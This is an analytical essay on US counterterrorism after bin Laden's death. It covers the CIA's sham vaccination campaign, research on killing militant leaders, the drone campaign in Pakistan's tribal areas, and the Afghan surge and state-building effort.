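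The CIA's attempt to confirm bin Laden's presence harmed people who had no part in the search. It hired a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign as cover for collecting DNA from children in the compound, to compare with DNA from bin Laden's sister, who had died in Boston. Afridi's team began in a poor part of Abbottabad in March 2011 and moved a few weeks later to the rich suburb where bin Laden lived. The health workers did not know the campaign's real purpose. One nurse reportedly got into the compound, but it is unclear whether she obtained any DNA. The Guardian exposed the scheme on 11 July, and a Pakistani court later sentenced Afridi to 33 years in prison.

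The TTP and other militants had long claimed that vaccines were a Western plot to sterilise Muslims. Now they could point to a vaccination campaign that had been a front for spying. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) studied the aftermath using household survey data on 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012.

Most Pakistani children who get a first dose of polio vaccine get it within three months of birth. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann therefore compared children born after the news broke with children who were already over three months old at the time. They tested whether vaccination fell further in districts where Islamist parties had done well in the 2008 election, since parents there were more likely to hear and believe the militants. This difference-in-differences method controls for fixed differences between districts and for changes that affected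 the whole country. They counted only doses that interviewers could see on a vaccination card.

Vaccination rates in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support fell by 23% to 39% relative to districts at the 10th percentile. A rise of one standard deviation in Islamist support was associated with a drop of 5.8 percentage points in first polio doses and 5.4 points for the measles vaccine and the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. Rates for the polio and combined vaccines fell about three points more among girls than boys, which fits the sterilisation rumour. Before the news, vaccination rates had followed similar trends in districts with high and low Islamist support.

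These results cannot separate the effect of the CIA's scheme from the effect of the propaganda that exploited it. They also leave out any fall in vaccination that was the same in every district, so the national loss could be larger than the gap between districts suggests. The number of vaccination drives changed no differently in the more Islamist districts than elsewhere, so parents' refusal is a likelier explanation than a lack of drives. The effect weakened for children born after mid-2012, perhaps because vaccinators had begun to work with religious leaders.

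The evidence on disease is weaker. Islamist support one standard deviation higher was associated with about 0.8 more polio cases per district per year, a 93% increase over the average. But that result comes from four years of data, and one of the two later years is 2014, when militants had been murdering health workers for two years. The violence may have caused some of the extra cases.

In January 2013 the deans of twelve American public health schools protested to Obama about the CIA's use of vaccination programmes as cover, and the White House later announced that the agency would stop the practice. The scheme would have been valuable if it had turned a 50% or 70% estimate into near certainty, but Obama ordered the raid without a DNA match.

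### What removing a leader achieves

Leadership targeting, which scholars sometimes call decapitation, means killing or capturing a group's leaders to weaken it. Three studies by American political scientists tested it on large samples and appeared to reach opposite conclusions. The first was Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009).

| | Jordan (2009) | Price (2012) | Johnston (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
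| Sample | 298 cases in which a group lost a leader, 1945–2004 | 207 terrorist groups, 1970–2008 | 118 attempts on top leaders in 90 campaigns against insurgents, 1975–2003 |
| Comparison | Groups that lost a leader and groups that did not | How soon groups ended, with and without losing their top leader | Successful attempts and failed ones |
| Result | 53% of groups that lost a leader collapsed, against 70% of the others | Groups that lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times likelier to end | After a success, wars were likelier to end, governments likelier to win, and violence likelier to fall |

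Jordan concluded that removing leaders did not help and might even keep some groups going. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) also reports her warning that survivors may become deadlier as younger and more radical men take over. But her comparison is weakened by the fact that a group that lasts for decades has many chances to lose a leader. A group that falls apart within months will rarely have lost its leader to the police first, so it counts as a collapse without decapitation. That alone could explain much of the gap between 53% and 70%.

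Bryan Price, an American army officer, objected in *Targeting Top Terrorists* that Jordan counted a strike as successful only if the group collapsed within two years. He thought this test was too strict, so he measured each group's whole lifespan. Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, replied that about 70% of the groups in Price's data were still active two years after losing a leader, and that a group that ended ten years after the loss probably ended for another reason. Price's result could also have arisen because a government that is already winning has more informers and finds leaders more easily. The loss of a leader may then be a symptom of a group's decline as well as a cause.

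Patrick Johnston's design in *Does Decapitation Work?* deals with this problem better. He criticised earlier security research for looking only at cases where a leader had been removed, and he compared successful attempts to remove leaders with failed ones. Whether a bomb lands while a leader is in the room is partly luck, but luck matters less for arrests, since a stronger government will make more of them. Jordan also objected that Johnston did not compare these groups with ones whose leaders nobody had attacked, and that his data stopped in 2003, before many strikes that failed to destroy the group they targeted.

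Price and Jordan studied terrorist groups, whereas Johnston studied insurgents, who often held territory and fought armies, and some of whom did not target civilians. Johnston has the best evidence that killing an insurgent leader can help a government win a war, but that evidence is much less applicable to a small international group that depends on a few hidden planners.

Price and Jordan both found that older groups better withstand the loss of a leader. In Price's data, the effect of the loss shrinks as a group ages, and little or none remains after about twenty years. Al-Qaeda was 23 years old when bin Laden died, so neither study gave much reason to expect it to collapse. Jordan later argued in *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* that the deaths of bin Laden and other senior members were unlikely to cause al-Qaeda to decline significantly.

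### From bin Laden to Zawahiri to al-Adl

About six weeks after the raid, al-Qaeda named Ayman al-Zawahiri, an Egyptian surgeon who had been bin Laden's deputy for years, as his successor. The group survived, as Price's and Jordan's findings on group age would suggest, but a group can survive and still be weakened. Price argues that losing a leader damages a group when the leader matters to its success and is hard to replace. Al-Qaeda filled bin Laden's position quickly, but Zawahiri lacked his reputation.

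Zawahiri's worst failure was losing the Iraqi branch, which became the Islamic State. Bin Laden might have handled its leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, better, but he had not controlled the branch either. Attacks on the West began to fall years before bin Laden's death, so the drop is hard to credit to it. American drones also killed several of his most experienced lieutenants soon after the raid, so nobody can isolate the effect of losing him.

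After Zawahiri's death in 2022, member states told the UN Monitoring Team that Saif al-Adl, a former Egyptian army officer, had taken over in practice and was living in Iran, which Iran denies. Al-Qaeda would find it awkward to announce him as leader because many of its Sunni supporters regard Iran's Shia government as an enemy, and because the Taliban have never admitted that Zawahiri died in their capital.

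Al-Qaeda has now survived four years without a declared leader. It may no longer depend much on one, or its centre may have little left to direct. If the reports about al-Adl are right, he has a protection that bin Laden lacked in Abbottabad, because even if the Americans knew where he lived, they would have to attack inside Iran to kill him.

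## Drone strikes on Pakistan's tribal areas

By 2007 al-Qaeda had a haven again, this time in Pakistan's tribal areas. The United States could not invade, because Pakistan had nuclear weapons and American troops in Afghanistan depended on supplies that came through its port and roads. Pakistani officers had helped catch Khalid Sheikh Mohammed and other al-Qaeda leaders, and the army was fighting some of the militants in the tribal areas. But Pakistan also sheltered the Haqqani network and the Afghan Taliban, who were killing American soldiers across the border. When American commandos raided a village in South Waziristan in September 2008, Pakistan protested and briefly closed the main supply road. After that the United States relied almost entirely on drones, remotely piloted aircraft that can watch a house for hours and then fire a missile at it.

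### A region outside ordinary law

The Federally Administered Tribal Areas had seven districts, called agencies, and about 3.2 million people at the 1998 census. Britain had governed them at a distance through tribal elders and officials called political agents, and Pakistan mostly kept that system, as Johnston and Sarbahi (2016) explain in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*. Ordinary courts had no authority there, and a political agent could punish a whole tribe for one member's crime. Residents could not vote in national elections until 1997. Pakistan ended this separate status only in 2018, when it merged the areas into a neighbouring province.

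American drones mainly attacked three groups in the tribal areas. Al-Qaeda probably had a few hundred members there. The TTP, an alliance that some 40 militant leaders formed in 2007, wanted to overthrow the Pakistani government. The Haqqani network had been in North Waziristan since the 1970s and fought in Afghanistan. The three groups cooperated, so Pakistan could not easily attack its enemy, the TTP, without also disturbing the Haqqani network, which it wanted to preserve.

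Pakistan's army alternated between fighting and bargaining. It sent troops into South Waziristan in 2004, then signed a peace deal with the local commander Nek Mohammed, but the deal soon collapsed. *The Wane of Command* (Rigterink, 2020) cites a count of 24 such deals between the government and militant groups. In October 2009 a much larger offensive drove the TTP out of its main bases in South Waziristan. Many of its fighters moved to North Waziristan, where the Haqqanis were based, and for years the army resisted American requests to clear that area too. It finally attacked in June 2014, and about a million people fled their homes.

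### Private consent and public protest

The first known drone strike in Pakistan killed Nek Mohammed on 17 June 2004. Pakistan's army claimed responsibility for that strike and for one in October 2006 that killed about 80 people, many of them boys, at a religious school in the Bajaur agency. In private, Pakistan let the CIA fly drones from Shamsi, an airfield in the south-western province of Balochistan, and agreed on which parts of the tribal areas they could cover. According to a leaked American cable from August 2008, Prime Minister Yousaf Raza Gilani told the ambassador that his government would protest in parliament and then ignore the strikes.

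This arrangement let Pakistan's leaders benefit from strikes on their enemies without taking the blame for villagers' deaths. It also weakened the American legal case for them. A state may use force on another's territory with its consent, but the United States could hardly cite consent that Pakistan denied giving. Rigterink dates the end of that consent to 2013. Nawaz Sharif, who became prime minister again that year, repeatedly demanded an end to the strikes, according to *Drone strikes in Pakistan*, an online encyclopedia article. The CIA continued the strikes, though less often.

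### Named men and patterns of behaviour

The CIA carried out two kinds of strike. In a "personality strike" it targeted a person it had identified and located. In a "signature strike" it targeted unidentified people because they behaved like militants, for example by training at a compound or driving armed towards the Afghan border. In 2008 President Bush allowed more signature strikes and stopped giving Pakistan advance notice. President Obama kept this policy and used it far more.

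| Year | Strikes |
|---|---|
| 2004–2006 | 6 |
| 2007 | 5 |
| 2008 | 36–38 |
| 2009 | 53 |
| 2010 | about 120 |
| 2011 | 73 |
| 2012 | 48 |
| 2013–2016 | 60–70 in all |
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 1 or 2 |

Most of these figures come from New America, a Washington think tank that tracked the strikes through news reports, and other counts differ by a few each year.

Militant leaders made up only 2% or 3% of the people New America estimated that drone strikes had killed in Pakistan by August 2014. It listed 64 leaders, including 38 senior al-Qaeda figures. The 64 included the TTP's first two leaders, Baitullah Mehsud, killed in 2009, and Hakimullah Mehsud, killed in 2013, as well as Atiyah Abd al-Rahman, who had handled much of bin Laden's correspondence.

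Innocent behaviour can fit the pattern that prompts a signature strike. On 17 March 2011 missiles hit an open-air meeting at Datta Khel in North Waziristan and killed about 40 people. Residents and Pakistani officials said that tribal elders had met to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. American officials, speaking anonymously, said that the dead were militants. Some militants did attend, so both accounts could be partly true. But armed men at a meeting are weak evidence of terrorism in a region where most men carry guns.

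Even long surveillance did not remove the risk of unintended deaths. In January 2015 the CIA struck an al-Qaeda compound after watching it for hundreds of hours, and killed two hostages, an American and an Italian, without knowing they were inside.

### Counting the dead

The main rival to New America's count came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London. The Express Tribune reported both counts in the first half of 2014, New America's in *At least 1,623 militants killed in US drone strikes* and the Bureau's on the campaign's tenth anniversary. These totals are the easiest to compare because the CIA launched almost no strikes between the two reports.

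| | Bureau, June 2014 | New America, January 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 385 | 370 |
| People killed | 2,306–3,735 | 2,080–3,428 |
| Civilians killed | 416–957 | 258–307 |
| Civilians as a share of the dead | 18–26% | 9–12% |

By early 2018 the Bureau had recorded 430 strikes and between 2,515 and 4,026 deaths, as Dagia and Popalzai (2018) report in *Explore the data*. Its final estimate of civilian deaths is 424 to 969. New America's estimate is 245 to 303 and the Long War Journal's is 158, according to *American drone strikes in Pakistan*.

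The trackers nearly agree on the number of strikes and roughly agree on total deaths, so most of the gap comes from how they classified the dead. A news report might say that a missile killed eight people in a house, five of them "suspected militants". One tracker might count the other three as civilians, while another puts them in a separate category. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Light on the Accuracy of the CIA's Predator Drone Campaign* lists 68 of the 1,372 people killed in strikes up to June 2010 as clearly civilians, or 5%. The status of another 206 is unknown, and if they were all civilians, the share would rise to 20%.

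The Bureau also used a wider range of sources, adding field investigations, legal documents and NGO research to press reports (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, *Drone strikes*). Its first full count found about 40% more deaths than people generally claimed (Woods, 2011). The Bureau also found that the CIA had struck some sites a second time and killed people who had come to help the wounded (Airwars, *The Covert Drone Wars Archive*). One strike can change a total considerably. A tracker that blamed the CIA for the 2006 attack on the school in Bajaur, and thought the dead were pupils, counted dozens more civilian deaths than one that accepted Pakistan's version.

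American officials gave much lower figures for civilian deaths. In 2011 a counterterrorism official said the strikes had killed about 2,050 people, all but 50 of them combatants, according to a Bureau report that Loewenstein republished. At the time, the Bureau had credible reports of at least 385 civilian deaths. In 2016 the Obama administration estimated that its strikes outside war zones had killed 64 to 116 civilians between 2009 and 2015, a figure that also covered Yemen, Somalia and Libya. The official figures may be lower partly because officials tended to assume that any man of military age was a militant, as Rigterink notes. Officials also had intelligence that journalists lacked, but they published too little of it for anyone to check their figures.

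Pakistan's figures do not establish how many civilians the strikes killed. A leaked document from the tribal areas' administration listed at least 147 civilians killed between 2006 and 2009, 94 of them children, according to The New Republic's *Civilian Casualties of Drone Strikes*. Militants often sealed off the site of a strike, and they had reasons both to exaggerate civilian deaths and to hide the deaths of commanders. Most newspapers could not send reporters to the area. The Bureau and New America relied on many of the same reports, so their figures may contain the same errors even where they agree.

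On this evidence, a safe estimate is that the strikes killed several hundred civilians, and the American figures are probably too low. The exact civilian share of the deaths is unknown. Other forces killed more civilians in the same war. Crawford, writing for Brown University's Costs of War project, notes that militants killed thousands of Pakistani civilians and that Pakistan's own forces killed others with mortars and bombs.

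### Whether violence fell

The CIA sent more drones where there were more militants, so a simple comparison would show more terrorism in places with more strikes. Johnston and Sarbahi tried to avoid this problem by looking at the timing of strikes within each tribal agency. They argued that the week of a strike depended partly on luck, such as cloud cover, whether a drone was free and whether an official who could approve the strike was at work. Their data covered the seven agencies from January 2007 to September 2011, or 1,729 agency-weeks. They controlled for lasting differences between agencies and for anything that affected all of them in the same week.

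An agency suffered 0.88 terrorist attacks in an average week, but 0.68 in a week with a drone strike. The number of people killed or wounded fell from about 2.8 to 1.7, though Johnston and Sarbahi warn that this estimate of the drop is probably too large. They found no firm evidence that the effect lasted beyond the week of the strike. Militants may simply have stayed indoors until the danger passed. The study counted attacks on civilians in and around the tribal areas, so it cannot show whether strikes prevented plots against London or New York.

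Mir and Moore, in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* (2019), found a bigger and longer-lasting effect. They compared areas where American drones could fly with areas where they could not, before and after the programme expanded. Areas where the drones flew had 9 to 13 fewer insurgent attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month. In the year before, those areas had suffered about 21 attacks and 100 casualties a month. The drones killed too few people to explain the drop. Mir and Moore attribute much of it to fear, since militants who expected a strike travelled less, avoided telephones and suspected one another of spying.

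Their comparison captures the effect of living under drones for months, which a week-to-week comparison largely misses. But other events can more easily distort it. Pakistan's army attacked different agencies at different times, and Pakistan did not choose the permitted flying areas at random. Still, the two designs have different weaknesses, and both suggest that drones suppressed militant activity nearby.

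Mir (2018), in *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?*, studied the groups themselves, partly through fieldwork. He argued that success depends on "legibility" (how well a government and its local partner can tell who people are and where they live) and on how quickly they act on that information. The United States had too little of either in Waziristan before 2008. After it sent more drones and analysts, al-Qaeda and the TTP lost bases, suffered desertions and split. Mir thinks these effects lasted until 2014.

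Al-Qaeda's own papers support part of this. *Were Drone Strikes Effective?* (2022), a study of captured al-Qaeda documents, lists three effects American officials claimed for the strikes: al-Qaeda lost personnel, its leaders lost control, and it considered leaving the tribal areas. Bin Laden's letters are good evidence for the last claim. In 2010 he advised members there to move to Kunar, an Afghan province whose mountains and trees would hide them from aircraft, and he told operatives to stay in their safe houses on clear days.

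In 2018, the economists David Jaeger and Zahra Siddique reported that drone strikes which failed to kill a leader had strong effects on Taliban violence in Pakistan, which they interpreted as both revenge and deterrence. They used time-series models, which can track how violence by one side follows violence by the other. Revenge adds attacks and deterrence prevents them, so the average effect could be small even if both effects are large.

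Militants could also move out of range. Johnston and Sarbahi found no rise in violence within 150 kilometres of an agency after a strike. But *The drawbacks of drones* argues that strikes pushed militants into cities, where they knew the ground less well, faced a stronger government and turned to attacks on civilians. It found more of these urban attacks as a result of strikes that killed militants. The two results can both be true because Karachi and Lahore are much more than 150 kilometres from the tribal areas. If the second is right, violence fell locally in part because militants moved their attacks elsewhere.

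### What happened when a missile killed the leader

Rigterink asked whether killing a leader made his group less violent, by comparing strikes that killed their target with strikes that missed. Johnston used the same method on insurgent leaders, but Rigterink could also follow each group over time. She read the Bureau's accounts of 443 strikes between 2004 and 2015 and found 137 aimed at someone described as a leader. An independent Stanford University database also identified the target as a leader in only 45 of those strikes, 15 of which killed him. The misses seem to have been mostly due to chance, as when the target had just left the building.

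Groups carried out more attacks after losing a leader than after a near miss. The increase was statistically significant in three of the following six months, when it ranged from 48% to 70%. Near misses had no clear effect. Unclaimed attacks and attacks on civilians also rose, and groups seemed more likely to split. Rigterink therefore suspects that new leaders had trouble controlling their men. A leader may want to limit attacks that reduce public support for the group, while a young fighter may care more about revenge or promotion. To restrain him, the leader has to send orders and punish disobedience, and both can reveal the leader's location.

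The result depends heavily on what counts as al-Qaeda. Rigterink included attacks by its branches in Iraq, the Arabian Peninsula and North Africa, which made up more than 97% of the al-Qaeda attacks in her data. When she counted only core al-Qaeda and its South Asian branch, the increase disappeared. In the main analysis, the extra attacks took place outside Pakistan and Afghanistan, so the finding requires that deaths in Waziristan loosened control over fighters in Yemen or Iraq. Rigterink defends this by saying that al-Qaeda's leaders tried to manage the branches and that some branch leaders spent time in the tribal areas. But the Iraqi branch had ignored Zawahiri while he was alive, which makes it doubtful that he or his colleagues had been holding the branches back.

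The TTP's history better supports the idea that killing leaders weakens control. After Baitullah Mehsud's death, his successor Hakimullah fought with a rival over the leadership. Hakimullah was reportedly ready for peace talks with the government when a drone killed him in November 2013. The group then split over whether to talk, and its attacks increased.

A drone programme can suppress a group while also weakening its leader's control over it. Suppose a group that moves freely carries out 20 attacks a month, and constant surveillance cuts this to 10. If its leader's death then raises the figure by half, the group carries out 15 attacks a month, more than before he died but fewer than without drones. Mir and Moore measured something like the fall from 20 to 10, and Rigterink measured something like the rise from 10 to 15. Rigterink notes that her comparison cannot show how much violence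 there would have been without the drone programme.

If most of the benefit comes from militants' fear of being watched, the CIA could get much of it without killing every leader it finds. It might still be worth killing someone who plans attacks abroad, but it would make less sense to kill a commander who could enforce a ceasefire.

### Whether strikes created recruits

The "blowback" argument is that strikes kill civilians, which angers their relatives and neighbours and leads some of them to join the militants. The Carnegie Endowment notes that both former American commanders and human rights organisations have made this argument.

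In a 2018 study based mainly on interviews, including some with 167 well-informed adults from North Waziristan, the political scientist Aqil Shah found no evidence that drone strikes significantly increased militant recruitment, either locally or across Pakistan. Butt (2019) welcomed the article as a change from a debate that had been more heated than informative. In War on the Rocks, a researcher who had interviewed people from the tribal areas reported that those in the sample who supported the strikes had opposed them at first and changed their minds between 2009 and 2011, as targeting improved. Many residents had good reason to hate the militants, who murdered elders and suspected informers.

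Interviews are limited evidence, though, because few active recruits will tell a visiting academic why they joined, and even well-informed adults may not know why a teenager did. A recruiter also needs only a few people, so strikes could help him recruit even if most of the population disliked him.

The best evidence for blowback concerns anger and revenge more than recruitment. Surveys cited by Johnston and Sarbahi link the strikes to anti-Americanism. Strong gusts make drones harder to fly, so economists have used wind as a natural experiment, and they found short-term rises in violence after strikes. That test works only if wind does not affect militant attacks in some other way. A rise within days is more likely to come from existing members taking revenge than from new recruits, who need time to join and train.

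Individual cases show that strikes could motivate people far from Pakistan. Faisal Shahzad, an American citizen living in Connecticut, trained with the TTP and tried to set off a car bomb in Times Square in May 2010. He said he was retaliating for drone strikes. Shah's interviews in Waziristan could not have detected someone like him. But Shahzad also objected to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, so it is unclear whether he would have attempted the attack without the drone strikes.

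Rigterink found no increase in attacks after strikes that killed civilians, but she cautions that attack trends in some of her comparisons already differed before the strikes. Johnston and Sarbahi say their data cannot measure recruitment. The strikes seem unlikely to have produced enough local recruits to outweigh the suppression of violence in the tribal areas. It is still unclear whether they inspired a few more people to attack Western countries, and those few could matter more to the United States than hundreds of fighters in Waziristan.

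### What the campaign needed

The drones needed airfields close enough for them to spend hours over a target. After the American air attack on a Pakistani border post in November 2011, Pakistan gave the Americans 15 days to leave the Shamsi airfield, and they were gone by mid-December. The CIA stopped its strikes for almost two months, and American officials said that militants used the time to regroup. The campaign survived because the drones could also fly from Afghanistan, and from then on it depended on the United States keeping bases there.

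The CIA could track phones from the air, but it also needed informants. Militants murdered people they suspected of spying, and they sometimes fooled the agency. In December 2009 a Jordanian doctor who had promised to lead the CIA to Zawahiri blew himself up at its base in Khost, in eastern Afghanistan, killing seven of its officers and contractors, one of the worst losses in the agency's history.

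Pakistan let drones attack some militants but not the Afghan Taliban's leaders around Quetta, the capital of Balochistan, so the strikes did not reach that part of the haven. The exception was in May 2016, when an American military drone killed the Taliban's leader, Akhtar Mansour, on a road in Balochistan.

Surveillance also had to be constant, which took analysts and linguists as well as aircraft. Drones were scarce because commanders in other countries wanted them too. When an unarmed drone found a target, its operators had to call for another aircraft, and the target might leave before it arrived. Since Johnston and Sarbahi found no firm effect after the first week, a long gap between strikes could let militants recover. Mir told the Irregular Warfare Podcast, in *Leadership Targeting and Drones* (2024), that governments should think about managing such threats instead of expecting victory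 or defeat.

The CIA stopped its strikes again at the end of December 2013, while Pakistan's government tried to negotiate with the TTP. In June 2014 militants attacked Karachi airport, the strikes resumed, and the army began its offensive in North Waziristan. Unlike drones, soldiers could search houses and hold roads, and the militants lost most of the ground they had controlled there. But many of them crossed into eastern Afghanistan.

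## Holding Afghanistan so that the haven would not return

Some of the drones that struck Pakistan's tribal areas flew from Afghanistan, where American troops had been fighting since 2001. By then, al-Qaeda had few members left in the country. Most of the troops had moved from hunting it to defending the Afghan government against the Taliban, because American officials believed that al-Qaeda would come back if the Taliban did.

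### The argument for building a state

In April 2002 President Bush called for an Afghan version of the Marshall Plan, the American programme that rebuilt Western Europe after the Second World War. That December Congress called for a new democratic government that would be multi-ethnic and "fully representative". The *Final Report* (2025) of the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) explains the reasoning behind these aims. Congress created SIGAR in 2008 as an independent office to audit the effort. The theory was that if the United States helped the Afghan government provide security, courts, schools, roads and jobs, Afghans would see it as legitimate. They would then stop supporting the Taliban, the Taliban would lose, and nobody would be left to invite al-Qaeda back.

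| Step in the argument | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Al-Qaeda would be much more dangerous with a haven in Afghanistan | It might do as well in Pakistan, where it already had one |
| The Taliban would let it return | They might restrain it, having lost power over it once |
| Only an Afghan government could keep the Taliban out | Local militias or a deal with the Taliban might protect the United States more cheaply |
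| That government needed public support | It might survive through force and bargains with powerful men |
| Better services would win that support | Afghans might care more about abusive officials or foreign troops |
| Foreigners could build such a government | Their money might corrupt it, and their soldiers might do its fighting |
| It would last after they left | It might be unable to pay or supply its own army |

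For the plan to work, all seven steps have to hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones did, the chance that all seven held would be 0.8⁷, or about 21%. An official could therefore find every step plausible and still be wrong to expect the plan to work. The 80% figure is invented, and a partial success would still have been worth something, since a government that held only Kabul and the main airfields could have made it hard for al-Qaeda to operate.

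The officials were probably right that the Taliban would shelter al-Qaeda's leaders again, since Zawahiri was living in Kabul when an American drone killed him in 2022. The claim that the government needed broad public support is more doubtful. To deny al-Qaeda a haven, a host only has to be willing and able to evict it, and a dictator or a warlord can be both. The political scientist Jacqueline Hazelton argued in *Bullets Not Ballots* (2021) that governments have usually beaten insurgents by buying off rival elites and using brute force, with little democratic reform.

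### A large force or a small one

The United States could try to keep the Taliban out with a large force or a small one. In counterinsurgency, a large force protects the population while the government gains strength. Soldiers clear insurgents from a district and stay there, so that people can cooperate with officials without the Taliban killing them for it. The American army's 2006 manual suggested at least 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 residents. Afghanistan had about 28 million people, so the whole country would have needed about 560,000. Foreign troops peaked at about 140,000, and the planned Afghan force was 352,000. Together they would have fallen short, so commanders had to choose which districts to protect.

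In a counterterrorism mission, a much smaller force of commandos, drones and intelligence officers hunts al-Qaeda and leaves most of the country to Afghans. This approach costs less and puts fewer soldiers in danger. But like the drone campaign in Pakistan, it needs airfields and informers, so it also depends on a friendly government or allied militias. If those partners collapse, the force has to leave or grow.

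For several years the United States pursued goals that called for a large force with a fairly small one. It gave Germany the job of reforming the police, Italy the courts, Britain the drug trade and Japan the disarming of militias. American Special Forces began training a new army in May 2002, and regular army units soon joined them. Those units were then sent to Iraq for the invasion and replaced by rotating National Guard units, according to SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023). In 2005 the American military counted 34,000 "trained" Afghan police officers, but only 3,900 of them had taken the basic eight-week course.

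### The surge debate of 2009

The United States had just over 32,000 troops in Afghanistan when President Obama took office in January 2009. By that autumn it had about 68,000, but the Taliban were still gaining ground. General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander, warned that defeating the insurgency might become impossible if his forces did not regain the initiative within twelve months. He wanted about 40,000 more troops. Vice President Biden preferred a narrower mission against al-Qaeda, and Bob Woodward's *Obama's Wars* (2010) describes a version of it with about 20,000 more. White House officials estimated that each extra soldier would cost about $1 million a year.

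| Plan | Extra American troops | Extra cost per year | What supporters expected | What critics expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McChrystal's request | 40,000 | $40 billion | Taliban gains would stop, giving Afghan forces time to grow | Afghans would depend even more on Americans |
| Biden's narrower mission | About 20,000 | $20 billion | Al-Qaeda would stay out without an open-ended war | The Taliban would take more ground, and informers would disappear with it |
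| Obama's decision | 30,000 | $30 billion | Afghans could start taking over in July 2011 | The Taliban would wait for the Americans to leave |

The two sides disagreed about whether a Taliban victory would bring al-Qaeda back in force. That October, James Jones, Obama's national security adviser, said that fewer than 100 al-Qaeda members were operating in Afghanistan and that they had no bases there. Biden took this to mean that most of the new troops would be fighting the wrong enemy in the wrong country. McChrystal's supporters answered that al-Qaeda was weak in Afghanistan because American troops were there.

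Karl Eikenberry, the American ambassador in Kabul and a former commander of American forces in the country, made the best forecast. In cables that leaked a few months later, he wrote that President Karzai was not an adequate partner, that more troops would make Afghans more dependent, and that the insurgency would last as long as it had sanctuaries in Pakistan.

Obama announced his decision on 1 December 2009, and American troop numbers peaked at about 100,000. The troops pushed the Taliban out of much of Helmand and Kandahar, so McChrystal was right that more troops could reverse the Taliban's gains. But the American advances were meant to give Afghan forces time to take over, and the deadline worked against this. SIGAR explains that American advisers had to improve security quickly while teaching Afghans to provide it. The advisers could win battles faster by supplying aircraft, medical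 evacuation, transport and planning themselves, so Afghan units learned to fight in a way they could not sustain alone.

In 2014 General Joseph Dunford, then the coalition commander, told senators that Afghan forces would deteriorate once the coalition left, and that the only question was how fast. In 2015 the Taliban captured the northern city of Kunduz, the Afghan army's 215th Corps collapsed in Helmand, and Obama delayed the withdrawal. American Marines later returned to Helmand.

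Supporters of the surge can blame the deadline, since it meant the Taliban and Pakistan knew how long they had to wait. But a longer surge would have helped only if the Afghan army had been learning to operate without American support, and it was mostly learning to depend on it. Biden's plan never got a fair test either. From 2015, about 10,000 American troops and a lot of air power kept the government in control of the cities while it lost the countryside. By then, however, the government had a far larger army than in 2009, partly paid for during the surge.

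### The Taliban's haven in Pakistan

While the United States was denying al-Qaeda a haven in Afghanistan, the Afghan Taliban had one in Pakistan. Their leaders regrouped around Quetta after 2001 and directed the war from there. Fighters crossed the border to rest, recruit in religious schools and get treatment for wounds. Pakistan still wanted a friendly government in Kabul and expected the Americans to leave eventually, so it had good reason to preserve the Taliban.

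The case of Abdul Ghani Baradar, the Taliban's second-in-command, shows how much control this gave Pakistan. Pakistani and American officers arrested him in Karachi in 2010. Afghan officials said he had been in contact with Karzai about peace, and many suspected that Pakistan had let the arrest happen to stop talks it did not control. Pakistan freed him in 2018 at American request, and he then led the Taliban's negotiators in Doha.

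The United States could not press Pakistan very hard to give up the Taliban while it relied on Pakistani supply routes. In its 2025 interim report, the Afghanistan War Commission wrote that Pakistan's unwillingness to deny the Taliban sanctuary had "enabled the insurgency in meaningful ways". The commission listed this among the themes it was still studying and said none of them were final conclusions.

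The haven in Pakistan explains well how the Taliban survived their weakest years, from 2002 to 2005, and why killing commanders in Afghanistan never defeated them. It cannot explain why Afghans joined them or why government soldiers later surrendered. In August 2021 some of the Taliban's fastest advances were in the north, far from Quetta and in provinces that had resisted them strongly in the 1990s.

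### Warlords, money and dependence

The Afghan government was supposed to win people over, but it drove some of them to the Taliban. The Americans relied on strongmen who had helped them in 2001, and these men used American power to settle private quarrels. "We drove people into the arms of the insurgency," said Nick Carter, a British general. He said that Gul Agha Sherzai, the governor of Kandahar, got coalition forces to attack people he wanted to be rid of by calling them Taliban.

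Yet some strongmen did keep the Taliban out. Abdul Raziq, a police commander in Kandahar, faced accusations of torture and secret killings, but American officers valued him because the areas he ran were secure. American agencies trained, armed and paid his men until the Taliban assassinated him in 2018. His success is hard to reconcile with the theory that good government defeats insurgents, but his kind of control depended on one man and made enemies elsewhere.

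Money made the problem worse. American reconstruction funding peaked at $16.6 billion in the 2010 financial year, more than a poor country could absorb, and commanders often won credit for how much they spent. In 2010 Kabul Bank, which handled the salaries of soldiers and police, nearly failed after well-connected shareholders stole about $982 million. The main beneficiaries included brothers of the president and vice president. That summer investigators arrested an aide to Karzai after a wiretap caught him asking for a bribe. Karzai had the aide released within hours, and the New York Times reported that the CIA was paying the aide.

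Afghanistan's government could not have funded itself. In 2020 it raised about $2.3 billion in revenue and received $8.6 billion in foreign grants. Elections did not give it much authority either. Only about 10% of eligible voters took part in the 2019 presidential election, and the two leading candidates held separate inaugurations on the same day in March 2020.

### Bonn, Iraq and the changing aims

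Some former officials trace the failure to the Taliban's absence from the Bonn talks in 2001. Douglas Lute, who oversaw the war at the White House under Bush and Obama, told SIGAR that their absence "set the fuse" for the fall of Kabul. Ronald Neumann, a former ambassador, replied that the Taliban had dissolved by 2002 and that nobody could reasonably have known they would matter again. That is a fair defence of the decision to leave them out in December 2001, but it is much less persuasive by 2005, when the insurgency was growing and the United States still had no serious plan to negotiate.

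Others blame the war in Iraq. David Barno, the American commander from 2003 to 2005, thought that Afghanistan would have gone very differently without it, and Lute said that drones, special forces and combat brigades always went to Iraq first. Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group, disagreed because she thought the small force in Afghanistan was already doing harm and a bigger one would have done more. Both views can be partly right. More trainers would probably have made the Afghan army stronger, but more raids based on what men like Sherzai told the Americans would have helped the Taliban.

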